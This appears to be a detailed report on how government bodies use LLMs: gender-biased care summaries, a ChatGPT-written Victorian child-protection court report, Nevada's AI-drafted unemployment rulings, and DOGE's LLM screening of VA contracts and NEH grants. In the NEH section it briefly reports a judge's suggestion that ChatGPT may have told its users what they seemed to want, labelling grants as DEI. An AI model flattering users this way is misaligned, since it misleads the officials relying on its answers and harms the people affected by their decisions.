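| Subjective descriptions | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

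Gemma used about 5 percent more physical health terms and about 8 percent more mental health terms for men than for women with identical needs. Both differences were statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any theme or individual word.

Gemma's wording sometimes differed more between men and women. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, "complex" 167 times and 105 times, and "disabled" 18 times and once. It often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes...") and a man's by describing the man. In one pair, it described an 84-year-old man living alone with a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility. The matching summary described a woman as independent and able to look after herself "despite her limitations". In another pair, the man's summary listed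 delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "health complications".

The models hardly invented anything. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added a condition that was not in the original. The differences came mostly from omitting or softening what the original said about women. A social worker who checked the woman's summary against her record would have found every sentence defensible, because she did have health complications. To see the problem, the social worker would have needed to compare her summary with the man's version, which exists only in an experiment.

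The average effect is small. Gemma used "unable" about 10 times per hundred summaries of men and 7 or 8 times per hundred summaries of women, so the gender difference in this word would not affect most people. But a council that runs thousands of cases through one model applies the same bias to all of them. Rickman also points out that a difference too rare to be statistically significant can still affect somebody. For example, BART added that a woman "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs" and left this out for an otherwise identical man.

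Nobody has shown that such wording changes how much care people receive. Rickman did not ask social workers to make decisions using the summaries, and expects that meeting the person would correct some first impressions, though probably not all. The study did not test Magic Notes or any other product councils use, and the two newer models it tested were small and date from 2024. Its results are most relevant where an LLM condenses an existing file for a manager or colleague who has not met the person. They are less relevant where a social worker checks a draft record of her own visit, because she can compare it with what she saw.

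The difference between Gemma and Llama 3 shows that councils can avoid this bias by choosing a different model. A later review, *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, concludes that choosing a model is a clinical decision. It also says that Gemma recast women's physical problems as emotional ones, which fits poorly with Rickman's counts, in which Gemma used mental health terms more often for men. A good result on one kind of text may not hold for another, since Rickman cites other research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content.

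Few social workers could choose a model on these grounds or would know which one their tool uses, so the council or the supplier has to run the test, and repeat it whenever the supplier changes the model. Rickman has published the code, which anyone with suitable care records can use.

### The Victorian court report

Council-approved tools at least have templates and suppliers who can fix them. Parker also mentions "shadow use" of general-purpose products, which is less likely to be evaluated. The best-documented case of staff using such a product comes from the Australian state of Victoria, where a child protection worker used ChatGPT to help write a report for the Children's Court in or around September 2023. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), examined the case in its *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*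 (2024).

The case concerned a young child whose parents had been charged with sexual offences, though not against the child. The court had made interim orders removing the child from the parents' care and still had to decide on long-term arrangements. It needed the worker's report for that decision, and the report should have set out the risks to the child and the parents' ability to keep the child safe.

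One part of the report recorded that the father had used a child's doll for sexual purposes. A later part treated the same doll as a family strength, because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys" that supported the child's development. The report also referred to "alleged misconduct" and credited the adults with caring, supportive parenting. The department that runs child protection told OVIC that this language minimised the risk and could have led the department to do too little to protect the child.

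The report's format may partly explain the passage about the doll. Such reports have a section on family strengths and protective factors, which often mentions toys. If the worker's notes included a doll, a model writing the most probable paragraph about strengths could easily have included it there. An experienced worker would have known that the doll belonged under risk, and might have concluded that there was little to write under strengths.

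The worker's team manager reviewed and signed off the report, which then went to the court. About a week later, one of the department's lawyers read it on the day of a further hearing. The unusual language and weak risk assessment made the lawyer suspect that the worker had used ChatGPT. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. Neither the court nor the department had changed its decisions about the child because of the errors.

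In an interview with the department, the worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and to make the writing look more professional, such as by turning dot points into paragraphs. The worker also claimed to have removed identifying details and checked the output. OVIC did not accept that the worker had removed the names, because the suspect passages contained many of them, colleagues had seen the worker type clients' names into the tool, and removing and restoring every name would have used up the time the worker wanted to save. The passage about the doll also led OVIC to doubt that the worker had checked the output carefully.

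### How far the use had spread

Colleagues had known for three or four months, possibly longer, that the worker used ChatGPT, and had watched demonstrations of it. The department therefore reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled in a year. It found signs of ChatGPT in documents from 100 of them, including court reports, case notes, case plans and risk assessments. None of the other documents distorted the risk to a child as badly. OVIC read nine examples and agreed.

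The true figure could be higher or lower than 100. The reviewers had to rely on clues such as American spelling, sophisticated vocabulary and excessive praise, including a reference to a parent's "unwavering dedication". They often could not tell whether a poor passage came from ChatGPT or from the unit's generally poor practice, and they sometimes disagreed with each other. Some staff may have used ChatGPT and edited out the clues.

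One of the examples describes a family home with unwashed dishes, empty pizza boxes, a thick layer of dust, and mildew on the bathroom walls. A worker may have seen all of this, or may have typed only that the house was dirty and let the AI add typical details. In a court report, each detail would look like something a witness had observed, and the parents would have to dispute details that might be false.

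The department's logs showed that nearly 900 employees, almost 13 percent of its workforce, opened the ChatGPT website between July and December 2023. The logs did not show what anyone typed, so the number includes people who were only curious. The department's chief information officer emailed these employees to ask how they used such tools, and ten replied.

OVIC found that the department had seriously breached two privacy principles, one requiring personal information to be accurate and the other requiring it to be protected. The department had general policies on technology and privacy but gave ordinary staff no rules or training on generative AI. It had mentioned the risks in three sessions in May 2023, but these were only for managers and leaders.

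### What the regulator ordered

The compliance notice that OVIC issued in September 2024 required the department to do four main things:

- tell child protection staff not to use web-based or similar external AI text tools for their official duties;
- block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grammarly, from 5 November 2024 to 5 November 2026;
- look regularly for similar new tools, so that it could block them too;
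- prevent child protection staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, during the same two years.

The department also had to report to OVIC every six months on how well these measures were working. It accepted the findings on privacy but called the case an isolated incident. It also said that OVIC had not found any staff using generative AI for sensitive work. OVIC replied that it had found such use in a report to a court about a child's safety.

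A ban was reasonable for a department that could not see what its staff were typing into the tools and had received ten answers when it asked. But the ban also covered Grammarly, QuillBot and Wordtune, which help people correct or rephrase their writing, and some staff with dyslexia or limited English may have relied on them. The worker in this case also wanted help with writing. A secure tool that turned dot points into sentences would have met that need with much less risk, if the department had offered one and someone had tested that it added nothing.

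OVIC acknowledged that the risks might change if LLMs became better at understanding context, and LLMs have improved greatly since 2023. A current model would be much less likely to list the doll as a strength. It would also be less likely to produce the odd phrasing that alerted the lawyer, so its remaining errors would be harder to spot from style alone. A reader would have to compare the report with the case notes. The team manager either did not do this or did not notice the contradiction.

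The blocking period ended on 5 November 2026, and OVIC does not appear to have announced an extension. The notice set no end date for the instruction to staff. The June 2026 version of OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) says that staff should not use these tools to formulate decisions, carry out assessments or perform other administrative functions that may have consequences for individuals. It also bars staff from entering any personal information into them. OVIC's *Use of enterprise Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) covers products that agencies buy under contract, which may have better security.

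The guidance on public tools includes two fictional examples that address the problem of judgement more directly than the rules on privacy do. In the first, an employee has a chatbot write a report on whether a prisoner should get parole, makes no independent evaluation and recommends refusal. A supervisor notices that the reasoning is flawed, analyses the case again and rewrites the report. Sign-off works as intended in this example, but it requires the supervisor to redo the whole job.

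In the other example, a teacher gives a chatbot a term's notes on a student and asks for an email to the parents. The teacher dislikes the tone and regenerates it. The new version changes both the tone and the assessment of the student, and the teacher sends it.

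## AI verdicts on US unemployment appeals, contracts and grants

The chatbot in OVIC's parole example recommended an outcome, and the employee adopted it. American agencies have similarly used software on real cases to propose decisions that officials were supposed to make. Nevada's unemployment agency has been introducing a system that drafts rulings on benefit appeals. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), an LLM labelled contracts that the department might cancel. At the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds research and public programmes in subjects such as history and literature, ChatGPT labelled grants shortly before the government terminated more than 1,400 of them.

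### Nevada's draft rulings

When Nevada refuses someone unemployment benefits, that person can appeal to a referee, who hears the evidence and issues a written decision within 30 days, according to The Nevada Independent. In the summer of 2024 more than 10,000 appeals were outstanding, 1,500 of them left over from the pandemic, as an opinion column in The Nevada Independent pointed out. The state's employment department, DETR, had been working with Google since September 2023 on a way to speed up the rulings. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) and Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* describe the steps:

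1. The hearing takes place over Zoom, and software transcribes it.
2. A model receives the transcript and the documents in evidence, and compares the case with earlier ones and with state and federal law.
3. The model drafts a decision to approve, deny or modify the claim, with an analysis.
4. A referee checks the findings and the law, and signs.

The model runs on Vertex AI Studio, a Google cloud service. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024), a law journal's post about the plan, reports that a ruling is expected to take five minutes instead of three hours, but Gizmodo reports that it would take five minutes only "in some cases".

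In a description published by the association of state chief information officers (NASCIO, 2025), Nevada calls the tool an assistant, meant to automate the laborious parts of case review and free referees for critical analysis and legal interpretation. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* described the 2024 plan more bluntly, saying that the AI would issue a ruling and a state employee would check that it was correct. The second description fits the steps better, since the draft already contains the analysis and the interpretation.

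A referee can read about 1,200 words in five minutes, which is enough for a short ruling but not for the transcript. In *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals*, Okemwa quotes Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, who says the system saves time only "if the review is very cursory". This is slightly overstated, because if a ruling really takes three hours to write, a referee who spent an hour checking the draft would still save two, or 20,000 hours over 10,000 appeals. But Shah is right that a five-minute review would be cursory, and once managers have promised five minutes, a referee who takes an hour will look slow.

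### Facts that a court will not reopen

Unemployment appeals referees hear the cases themselves and watch the witnesses, which gives them a major advantage over an asylum caseworker who knows an applicant only from a transcript. But when AI drafts the decision, referees may skip the step of deciding whom to believe.

Suppose the warehouse worker who resigned over night shifts appeals. At the hearing she says she told her supervisor about her mother's stroke, and the supervisor says she never mentioned it. No statute settles who is right. The model might write, "The claimant did not inform her employer of her caring responsibilities," perhaps because the supervisor's answer was short and definite while hers rambled over two pages of transcript. A referee writing from scratch would have to choose between the two accounts and give a reason, but a referee reviewing the draft may not notice that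 it has already made the choice, because the sentence reads smoothly among the other findings and matches the supervisor's testimony.

A mistake like this can remain even if the claimant goes to court. American courts reviewing an agency's ruling generally accept its findings of fact if there is evidence for them, and look mainly for errors of law. The supervisor's testimony is evidence, so even a judge who would have believed the claimant would probably let the finding stand. A fact that the model had invented would be easier to overturn because nothing in the record would support it, but the claimant would still have to notice it and take the case to court, perhaps without a lawyer.

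### Nine out of ten

Google's contract, which state officials approved in August 2024, requires a 90 percent success rate, meaning that state workers must judge the decision correct nine times out of ten, according to Carson Now. In DETR's tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to take in all the documents. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, says the department has fixed both faults, but that teaching the AI to rule accurately "is taking a lot longer than we thought." The missing documents were the more worrying fault, because a referee can look up a doubtful statute but is less likely to notice an omission.

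Whether 90 percent is good depends on how appeals usually end. If referees upheld the agency in 80 percent of cases, a program that always upheld it would score 80 percent without reading anything. Even at the contract standard, one draft in ten would be wrong. In a backlog of 10,000, referees would have to find about 1,000 wrong rulings among 9,000 that need no correction. How often referees catch wrong drafts therefore matters as much as how often the model produces them. DETR does not appear to have published either rate.

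The referee's signature is the main safeguard. According to an AI-generated summary in Ground News' *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, two state workers also verify each draft before the referee signs, and the data stays in the continental United States under encryption keys the state controls. The extra review could help if the workers read the transcript, but it could also lead the referee to check the draft less carefully because colleagues have already approved it.

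Hoodline's *Nevada Lets Google's Robot Judge Tackle Jobless Appeals Backlog* (2026) reports that state senator Dina Neal called it "backwards" that claimants need not consent to AI review. Another state senator, Skip Daly, questioned how much faith to put in automated decisions. The state workers' union, AFSCME Local 4041, says AI should never replace public service workers' judgement. Requiring consent would protect claimants less than it seems to, because someone with rent due has little choice between a quick AI ruling and a human one that can take months.

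It is unclear whether the system has decided a live appeal. Route Fifty wrote in May 2025 as if it were already running. But *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Arab Times, reports that DETR was still "rolling out" the tool in March 2026 after poor accuracy had delayed it, and puts the total cost at $2.6 million. DETR does not appear to have announced a start since then or published an evaluation.

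The delay at least leaves time for a simple precaution. As soon as the hearing ends, and before any draft appears, referees could take a few minutes to note the outcome and the witness they believed. This would preserve the part of the job that depends on attending the hearing. DETR could also compare the notes with the signed rulings to learn how often a draft had changed a referee's mind.

### The VA's "munchable" contracts

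President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in January 2025 to cut federal spending. One of its engineers, Sahil Lavingia, wrote a script that used an LLM to label Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) contracts as either "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel them, or not munchable. Lavingia later published the prompt. The investigative newsroom ProPublica, which also had the script's results, asked experts to examine the prompt.

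The prompt begins by telling the model that it analyses government contracts and should describe who each contract is with, what it provides and who benefits. It then gives rules for applying the "munchable" label. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of ProPublica's reporting, quotes some of these rules. Anything that did not directly support patient care was munchable, while systems for electronic medical records and health IT "directly supporting patient care" were not.

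Under these rules, a hospital's internet connection could count as health IT that supports care, because doctors need it to open patients' records, or as overhead, because it doesn't itself treat patients. beSpacific's *Inside the AI Prompts DOGE Used to “Munch” Contracts* reproduces ProPublica's report that the script flagged a contract for internet service as cancellable. A VA contracting officer would have asked what would happen at the hospital if the service stopped, and would not have needed a definition of "directly". ProPublica judged that neither Lavingia nor the model had the knowledge to answer that question. Brandon Roberts, a ProPublica reporter, told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that the prompt was long, confusing and full of ambiguities.

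The script also did not give the model the full text of each contract. Federal contracts often open with forms and standard clauses, so the missing text can easily include the description of the work. The experts also criticised the use of older, general-purpose models.

The clearest errors concerned money. The model gave around 1,100 contracts a value of $34 million each, or about $37 billion in total, when some were worth only thousands. Anyone who had added up the column, or noticed the same figure 1,100 times, would have known that something was wrong. Finding the values required neither judgement nor an LLM. The emptywheel blog post *ProPublica Explains How DOGE’s AI Cut Support for Veterans Care* points out that Lavingia could have taken them from USA Spending, the government's public database, instead of having an LLM extract them from documents that were often out of date.

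### Who decided at the VA

Lavingia told ProPublica that he was sure the script had made mistakes and that he would "never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He blamed a lack of time and proper tools, and said he had known that others would vet the list. He gave VA employees the full list, with the munchable contracts at the top. He also said that no contract ended "without human review". According to ProPublica, the VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, also said that staff reviewed everything on the munchable list before deciding what to cut.

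This defence is stronger than it would be for many systems. VA employees knew the department and could get the full contracts, and some of the script's errors were absurd enough for anyone there to catch. If employees kept a large share of the contracts that the script labelled "munchable", they were using the list as one input among others.

But human review is a safeguard only if it reaches whoever decides, and the same employees told ProPublica that the process was so opaque that they could not see who made the final decision to cancel a contract. Both accounts may be true. Someone may have reviewed each contract, written that a hospital depended on it and sent the comment to a person who cancelled the contract anyway.

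Staff also say they sometimes had little time to respond when DOGE picked out contracts, according to ProPublica's main report, which Truthout's *How DOGE Created an Error-Prone AI Program* reprints. They were describing cuts made early in 2025, before Lavingia arrived, so this doesn't show how long anyone had with his list. The accounts do suggest how the order of the list could matter. An employee with one afternoon would start at the top, where every contract is already labelled as one that can be cancelled, and might never reach a wasteful one lower down.

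The VA cancelled hundreds of contracts. ProPublica's examples include blood sample analysis by Columbia University for a VA research project, social media tools for recruiting nurses, and help with assessing and improving nursing care. A person could defend cutting any of these, and some might have been cancelled without a script. The prompt's test is still poorly suited to them, because research and recruitment support patient care only indirectly. ProPublica reports that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations and their consequences for veterans, and named the AI tool among their concerns.

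### What ChatGPT saw of the humanities grants

Lawsuits by scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and individual grant holders have produced a much fuller record of what happened at the NEH. Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) set out that record, drawn from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, in her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* of 7 May 2026.

At the NEH, panels of scholars normally review a grant application, staff make recommendations, a council made up of the chair and 26 private citizens advises, and the chair decides. Chairs have followed the council more than 90 percent of the time because they trust the reviewers. They approve nearly everything that reaches them, much as a busy official might approve an AI's drafts, but experts have already read the applications.

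In early 2025, executive orders required agencies to end funding for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related causes. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March, two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, administered grants or reviewed humanities projects before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

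Fox then looked for more grants to terminate among those the staff had rated not applicable. He pasted descriptions from the staff's spreadsheet into ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and an instruction to answer in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." He did not define DEI and admitted he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh looked at any of the applications, the project websites or what the NEH's reviewers had written.

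Some of ChatGPT's answers were silly. It found DEI in the restoration of Albany's oldest Dutch colonial house, in an edition of ancient Roman laws and in tapes of the Boston Pops orchestra. It also answered "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes, with a sentence that did not mention diversity.

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that the users wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them. That is possible, but the prompt's wording explains much of the result. Nearly any humanities project relates "at all" to culture, history or access to them, and 120 characters leave no room to say that the connection is trivial.

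A more accurate model would have made the list less embarrassing but still unlawful. It would not have labelled the Dutch house and the plastics as DEI, but it would probably still have applied that label to a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black Americans during Reconstruction. When asked why the film counted as DEI, Fox testified, "It's focused on a singular race." McMahon found the label unconstitutional because it rested on race.

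### What the acting chair could change

Fox put ChatGPT's answers into the spreadsheets for the final decisions, in a column headed "DEI Rationale". Michael McDonald, then the NEH's acting chair, received the lists without knowing where the rationales came from. He later testified that AI was not an appropriate tool for identifying grants to terminate.

On 31 March Fox told McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and wanted him to stay on its side. Cavanaugh later admitted that no such pressure had come from the White House and called the message a tactic to speed things up. McDonald replied on 1 April that DOGE should let funding continue wherever the rationale made clear that a project had no DEI component. He added, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and Fox carried out most of the terminations the next day.

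McDonald tried to use the ChatGPT column to defend grants, but failed. Cavanaugh confirmed that a grant related to DEI could not go on the "keep" list, so a "Yes" in the column condemned it. A "No" did not protect a grant, because DOGE also terminated grants that carried no DEI label on the grounds that the Biden administration had awarded them and the aim was a "clean slate". Of about 1,477 grants on the lists to cancel, McMahon counts 1,057 that DOGE identified as DEI and terminated on that ground alone. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

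This makes it doubtful that ChatGPT decided much. Fox and Cavanaugh wanted to terminate nearly everything, and they could have written the rationales themselves or gone ahead without any. ChatGPT gave them a rationale for each grant faster than anyone reading the applications could have. McMahon found no example of Fox reading a DEI rationale, disagreeing with it and sparing the grant. The officials had largely decided already, so this was not delegation in the usual sense, but the output made a blanket cut look like a grant-by-grant review.

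DOGE wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the NEH. In the 1 April version, which McMahon reproduces, DOGE told grantees that the agency was "repurposing its funding allocations in a new direction" and did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. A scholar who had lost a grant because of a mistaken label had no way to learn of the label or correct it.

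### The argument that a person decided

The government defended the terminations partly by saying that McDonald had made them, and he testified that he "was the final decider". McMahon called his name on the letters a fig leaf. She did not accept his testimony because he had written the opposite in an email and could not explain why some grants had survived.

The government also argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon compared this to the comedian Flip Wilson's character who blamed the devil for her behaviour, and held that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government's two arguments are hard to reconcile, since one attributes the decision to an official who had not chosen the grants and the other attributes the reasons to software that cannot be held accountable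 for them. Both leave out the two men who ran the process.

McMahon declared the terminations unlawful because they violated the First Amendment's protection of speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and because Congress had given DOGE no authority over NEH grants. She ordered the government to rescind the letters but did not require it to pay out the money immediately. The ruling does not bar agencies from using AI on grants. Fox and Cavanaugh would have lost on authority even if they had read every application, and the legal standards for human review are a separate matter.

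Nevada and the VA both say that people make the decisions, but their circumstances differ enough from the NEH case that the ruling there is little evidence of whether they are right.

| | Nevada appeals | VA contracts | NEH grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model received | Hearing transcript and documents | Part of each contract | A short description |
| Who reviewed the output | Referee | VA employees | Two DOGE employees, then the acting chair |
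| What the reviewer knew of the case | Had heard the witnesses | Knew the department and could consult the contract | DOGE had read only the description |
| Time | Five minutes for some rulings, as planned | Unclear; little in an earlier round of cuts | Three weeks for about 1,477 grants |
| What happens if a specialist disagrees | Referee can refuse to sign | Unclear who decided | DOGE overruled the acting chair |

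Nevada's claim is the most believable on paper, because the referee knows the case, has legal authority over it and can reject the draft. The weak point is the time referees have for review, which DETR can fix. The VA's reviewers knew enough, but it is uncertain whether their objections counted. The NEH had plenty of specialists, but none of them could stop a termination. More time would have made little difference, because DOGE could have ignored McDonald even if he had gone through the lists properly. At ten minutes a grant, that would have taken him about 246 hours, or six working weeks.

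Outsiders can seldom check any of this, because a signed decision looks the same whoever made it. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the NEH terminations, and none mentioned ChatGPT. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* records that a preliminary injunction froze the terminations in July 2025. The court did not yet know ChatGPT's role. The prompt, the rationales and McDonald's deposition emerged only after McMahon ordered the government to complete the record and allowed the plaintiffs to question officials. Those orders produced about 3,700 more documents. Someone appealing over a few weeks of unemployment benefit is unlikely to obtain this kind of evidence, so Nevada would have to keep and publish figures on how often referees change a draft.

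## AI in drafting rules and policy reports

A federal regulation binds a whole industry, while terminating a grant affects one recipient. The agency that issues a regulation must also publish its reasons and defend them if somebody sues. US agencies now use LLMs to sort public comments on proposed rules and look for rules to repeal. At the Department of Transportation, leaders want Google's Gemini to write most of a new rule, including the reasons for it.

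### What goes into a rule

Suppose a statute requires the department to mandate "reasonable" measures against derailments caused by overheated wheel bearings. Trackside detectors can spot a hot bearing, so an official has to decide how far apart railways must install them. Placing them every 10 miles would catch more failures than every 25 miles but would cost more. The accident records are good for busy main lines but thin for short lines that carry a few trains a day. The official also has to decide whether to exempt small railways and what a train crew should do when a detector is broken.

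The Administrative Procedure Act governs how the department makes a binding rule. As Ascher (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, the agency usually publishes a proposal, takes public comments and issues a final rule with a detailed justification. A proposal can draw hundreds of thousands of comments, and the final document often runs to hundreds of pages. Only the regulatory text enters the Code of Federal Regulations and is binding. The rest, called the preamble, gives the agency's evidence, its reasons and its replies to objections. A maintenance engineer might report in a comment that the detectors miss hot bearings in extreme cold. The official then has to work out whether the engineer is right and, if so, whether to change the rule.

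A court can set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia restated the test in *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026). An agency fails the test if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or makes a decision too implausible to attribute to expertise. Judges may not substitute their own judgement for the agency's, so they could accept either 10 miles or 25 if the agency's reasoning held up. Lawyers call this requirement reasoned decision-making.

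An LLM can write a fluent justification for either distance. A draft preamble might include the sentence "The Department considered a 10-mile interval but concluded that the additional cost was not justified." This sentence describes the department's own deliberation, so it is false if nobody there considered 10 miles, even if 10 miles would cost too much. A caseworker can check an interview summary against the transcript, but this sentence has no such source.

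### The Transportation Department's plan

In December 2025 more than 100 Transportation Department employees, including senior lawyers and division heads, attended a demonstration of how Gemini could draft rules. ProPublica reported on it the following month, drawing on internal records and interviews with six employees. One of them recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations and that staff could do the rest.

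The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed some keywords into Gemini. Gemini produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency sets out a rule it intends to make. But one employee recalled that the regulatory text was missing. In the railway example, the draft would have included a long explanation of why detectors matter but no requirement for where to put them.

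This omission helps explain how the 80 to 90 percent figure could be roughly right but misleading. Most of the words in a rule are in the preamble, which the presenter reportedly dismissed as mostly "word salad". If the figure refers to the volume of text, a model might well produce that much. But the hardest choices are in the few pages that bind people, and the preamble is supposed to record how officials made them. If a model writes the preamble first, from keywords, it gives reasons for choices that no one has made yet.

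At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said getting a draft rule out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days, ready for the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the part of the White House budget office that reviews regulations. According to the meeting notes, he also said, "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ." He wanted "good enough", and said the department was "flooding the zone".

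Some of this can reasonably be defended. Writing a complex rule can take years, and people may be hurt while officials perfect a safety rule that would prevent accidents. A live demonstration is also weak evidence of how a specialist would use the tool with accident data and draft regulatory text in the prompt. Even on Zerzan's timetable, staff would have most of the 30 days left after Gemini had finished. White House reviewers and the public would then see the proposal before it became final.

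The 30 days would be enough if staff spent them making the choices in the rule. A 200-page preamble takes about three and a half hours to read. Checking it takes much longer, because someone has to look up each figure, precedent and claim about the evidence. The official in charge of the detectors might spend two weeks testing the case for 25 miles and never ask for the case for 10. One employee who saw the demonstration thought the presenter's vision was for staff "to proofread this machine product", and proofreading would not bring up the 10-mile option.

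Zerzan's wish to flood the zone with drafts is harder to defend, because producing more drafts with fewer experts leaves less time to review each one. The department has lost a net total of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office in January 2025, and more than 100 of those lost were attorneys. The people most likely to know that detectors fail in the cold may also be among those who left. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. Current models know far more than an intern about most subjects, but Horton's concern about injuries does not depend on that comparison, since a well-informed draft can miss a fact that only a field engineer knows.

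The department may also have been less ready than its leaders suggested. Zerzan called it "the first agency that is fully enabled to use AI to draft rules". Three months earlier, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT AI Strategy Part III Compliance Plan* (2025) had said that the department had a good strategy but lacked some of the core technical capabilities to carry it out at scale. Two senior technology officials in the administration also doubted the department was leading the way, and one told ProPublica the claim was "very much a marketing thing".

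### What has become of the plan

One staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration, which had not yet published it. No one, including the department, appears to have identified a published rule as drafted by Gemini or filed a lawsuit challenging a rule on that ground.

This is weak evidence that the department dropped the plan, because a reader cannot tell from a published rule how officials wrote it. Ascher advises people who comment on the department's proposals to ask whether it used AI. An answer would help courts and the public, but the department could decline to give one.

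An AI policy from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) is dated 26 August, but its effective date is still blank. Under the policy, a qualified and responsible employee must review and validate the results if staff use AI for a "final DOT action document". This is a better standard than proofreading, though the department does not define validation or say how much time it should take. The requirement may also not cover proposals, because they are not final. The demonstration was about proposals, and officials usually make the main choices at that stage.

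Under the same policy, the department automatically destroys prompts and outputs after seven days, so staff must move any that count as official records into a proper filing system before then. A prompt such as "Give the strongest reasons for a 25-mile interval" would show that the choice came before the reasons. If the employee who typed it does not consider it a record, it will be deleted long before the public comment period ends. In the humanities grants case, the court could see DOGE's ChatGPT prompt only because it had not been deleted.

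The department is more open about using AI on public comments. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), an extract from a Bloomberg report, reports that the department uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposal. These labels help describe public opinion but are a poor guide to which comments matter. The maintenance engineer, for example, might warmly support the detector rule and mention the cold in the last paragraph. If the AI correctly labelled that comment "supports", it would put the most important objection among the comments that officials have least reason to read closely.

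### DOGE's plan to delete half the rules

In mid-2025 DOGE, the cost-cutting team behind the contract and grant lists, proposed using AI to remove regulations. Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool* reports that DOGE estimated in a presentation that there were over 200,000 federal regulations and that 100,000 of them could be removed. Agencies were to complete their own lists of regulations to remove by 1 September. DOGE promised to save 93 percent of staff hours, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment.

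The presentation also listed early results, according to the Washington Post report excerpted in Lambert's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*. The tool had completed "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at the housing department, HUD, in under two weeks. It had also written all the deregulations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. If a lawyer needed half an hour to compare each HUD section with its statute, the work would take about 540 hours, or nearly seven lawyers working full time for the two weeks, which is possible for a large department but is not a saving of 93 percent.

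FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes the procedure, based on documents that the legal group Democracy Forward obtained. The tool, called SweetREX, recommended keeping, deleting or partly deleting each rule. Lawyers would review the suggestions, and agency staff would make the final decision. DOGE told staff they would be in control "every step of the way". But under the instructions, "the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case", and anyone who disagreed should enter a rationale in a spreadsheet.

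Under these instructions, agreeing with a deletion took no effort, but saving a rule required a written argument. A tired lawyer with 60 sections left would have had a reason to let doubtful ones be deleted. Normally, an agency that wants to repeal a regulation has to explain why. DOGE could have asked for a sentence of reasons either way, which would have balanced the effort and shown whether anyone had thought about the sections nobody defended.

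Some of the recommendations were wrong. A HUD employee told the Post that the tool had several times misread the wording and reported that a correct regulation went beyond its statute. The employee caught these errors because they knew the law. Nobody appears to have published how many sections the tool misread or how many of its errors staff missed. The model behind SweetREX is more than a year old, and a current one would probably misread fewer statutes.

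DOGE's estimate for public comments was the least realistic. DOGE said that legal and policy teams took about 36 hours to review more than 100,000 comments and that SweetREX would take 2.4 hours. The 36-hour figure gives the teams about 1.3 seconds per comment, which is too little time to read them, even if most were copies of a form letter that staff could group quickly. If DOGE believed that figure, it did not understand the work it was automating. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the review often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted to finish quickly.

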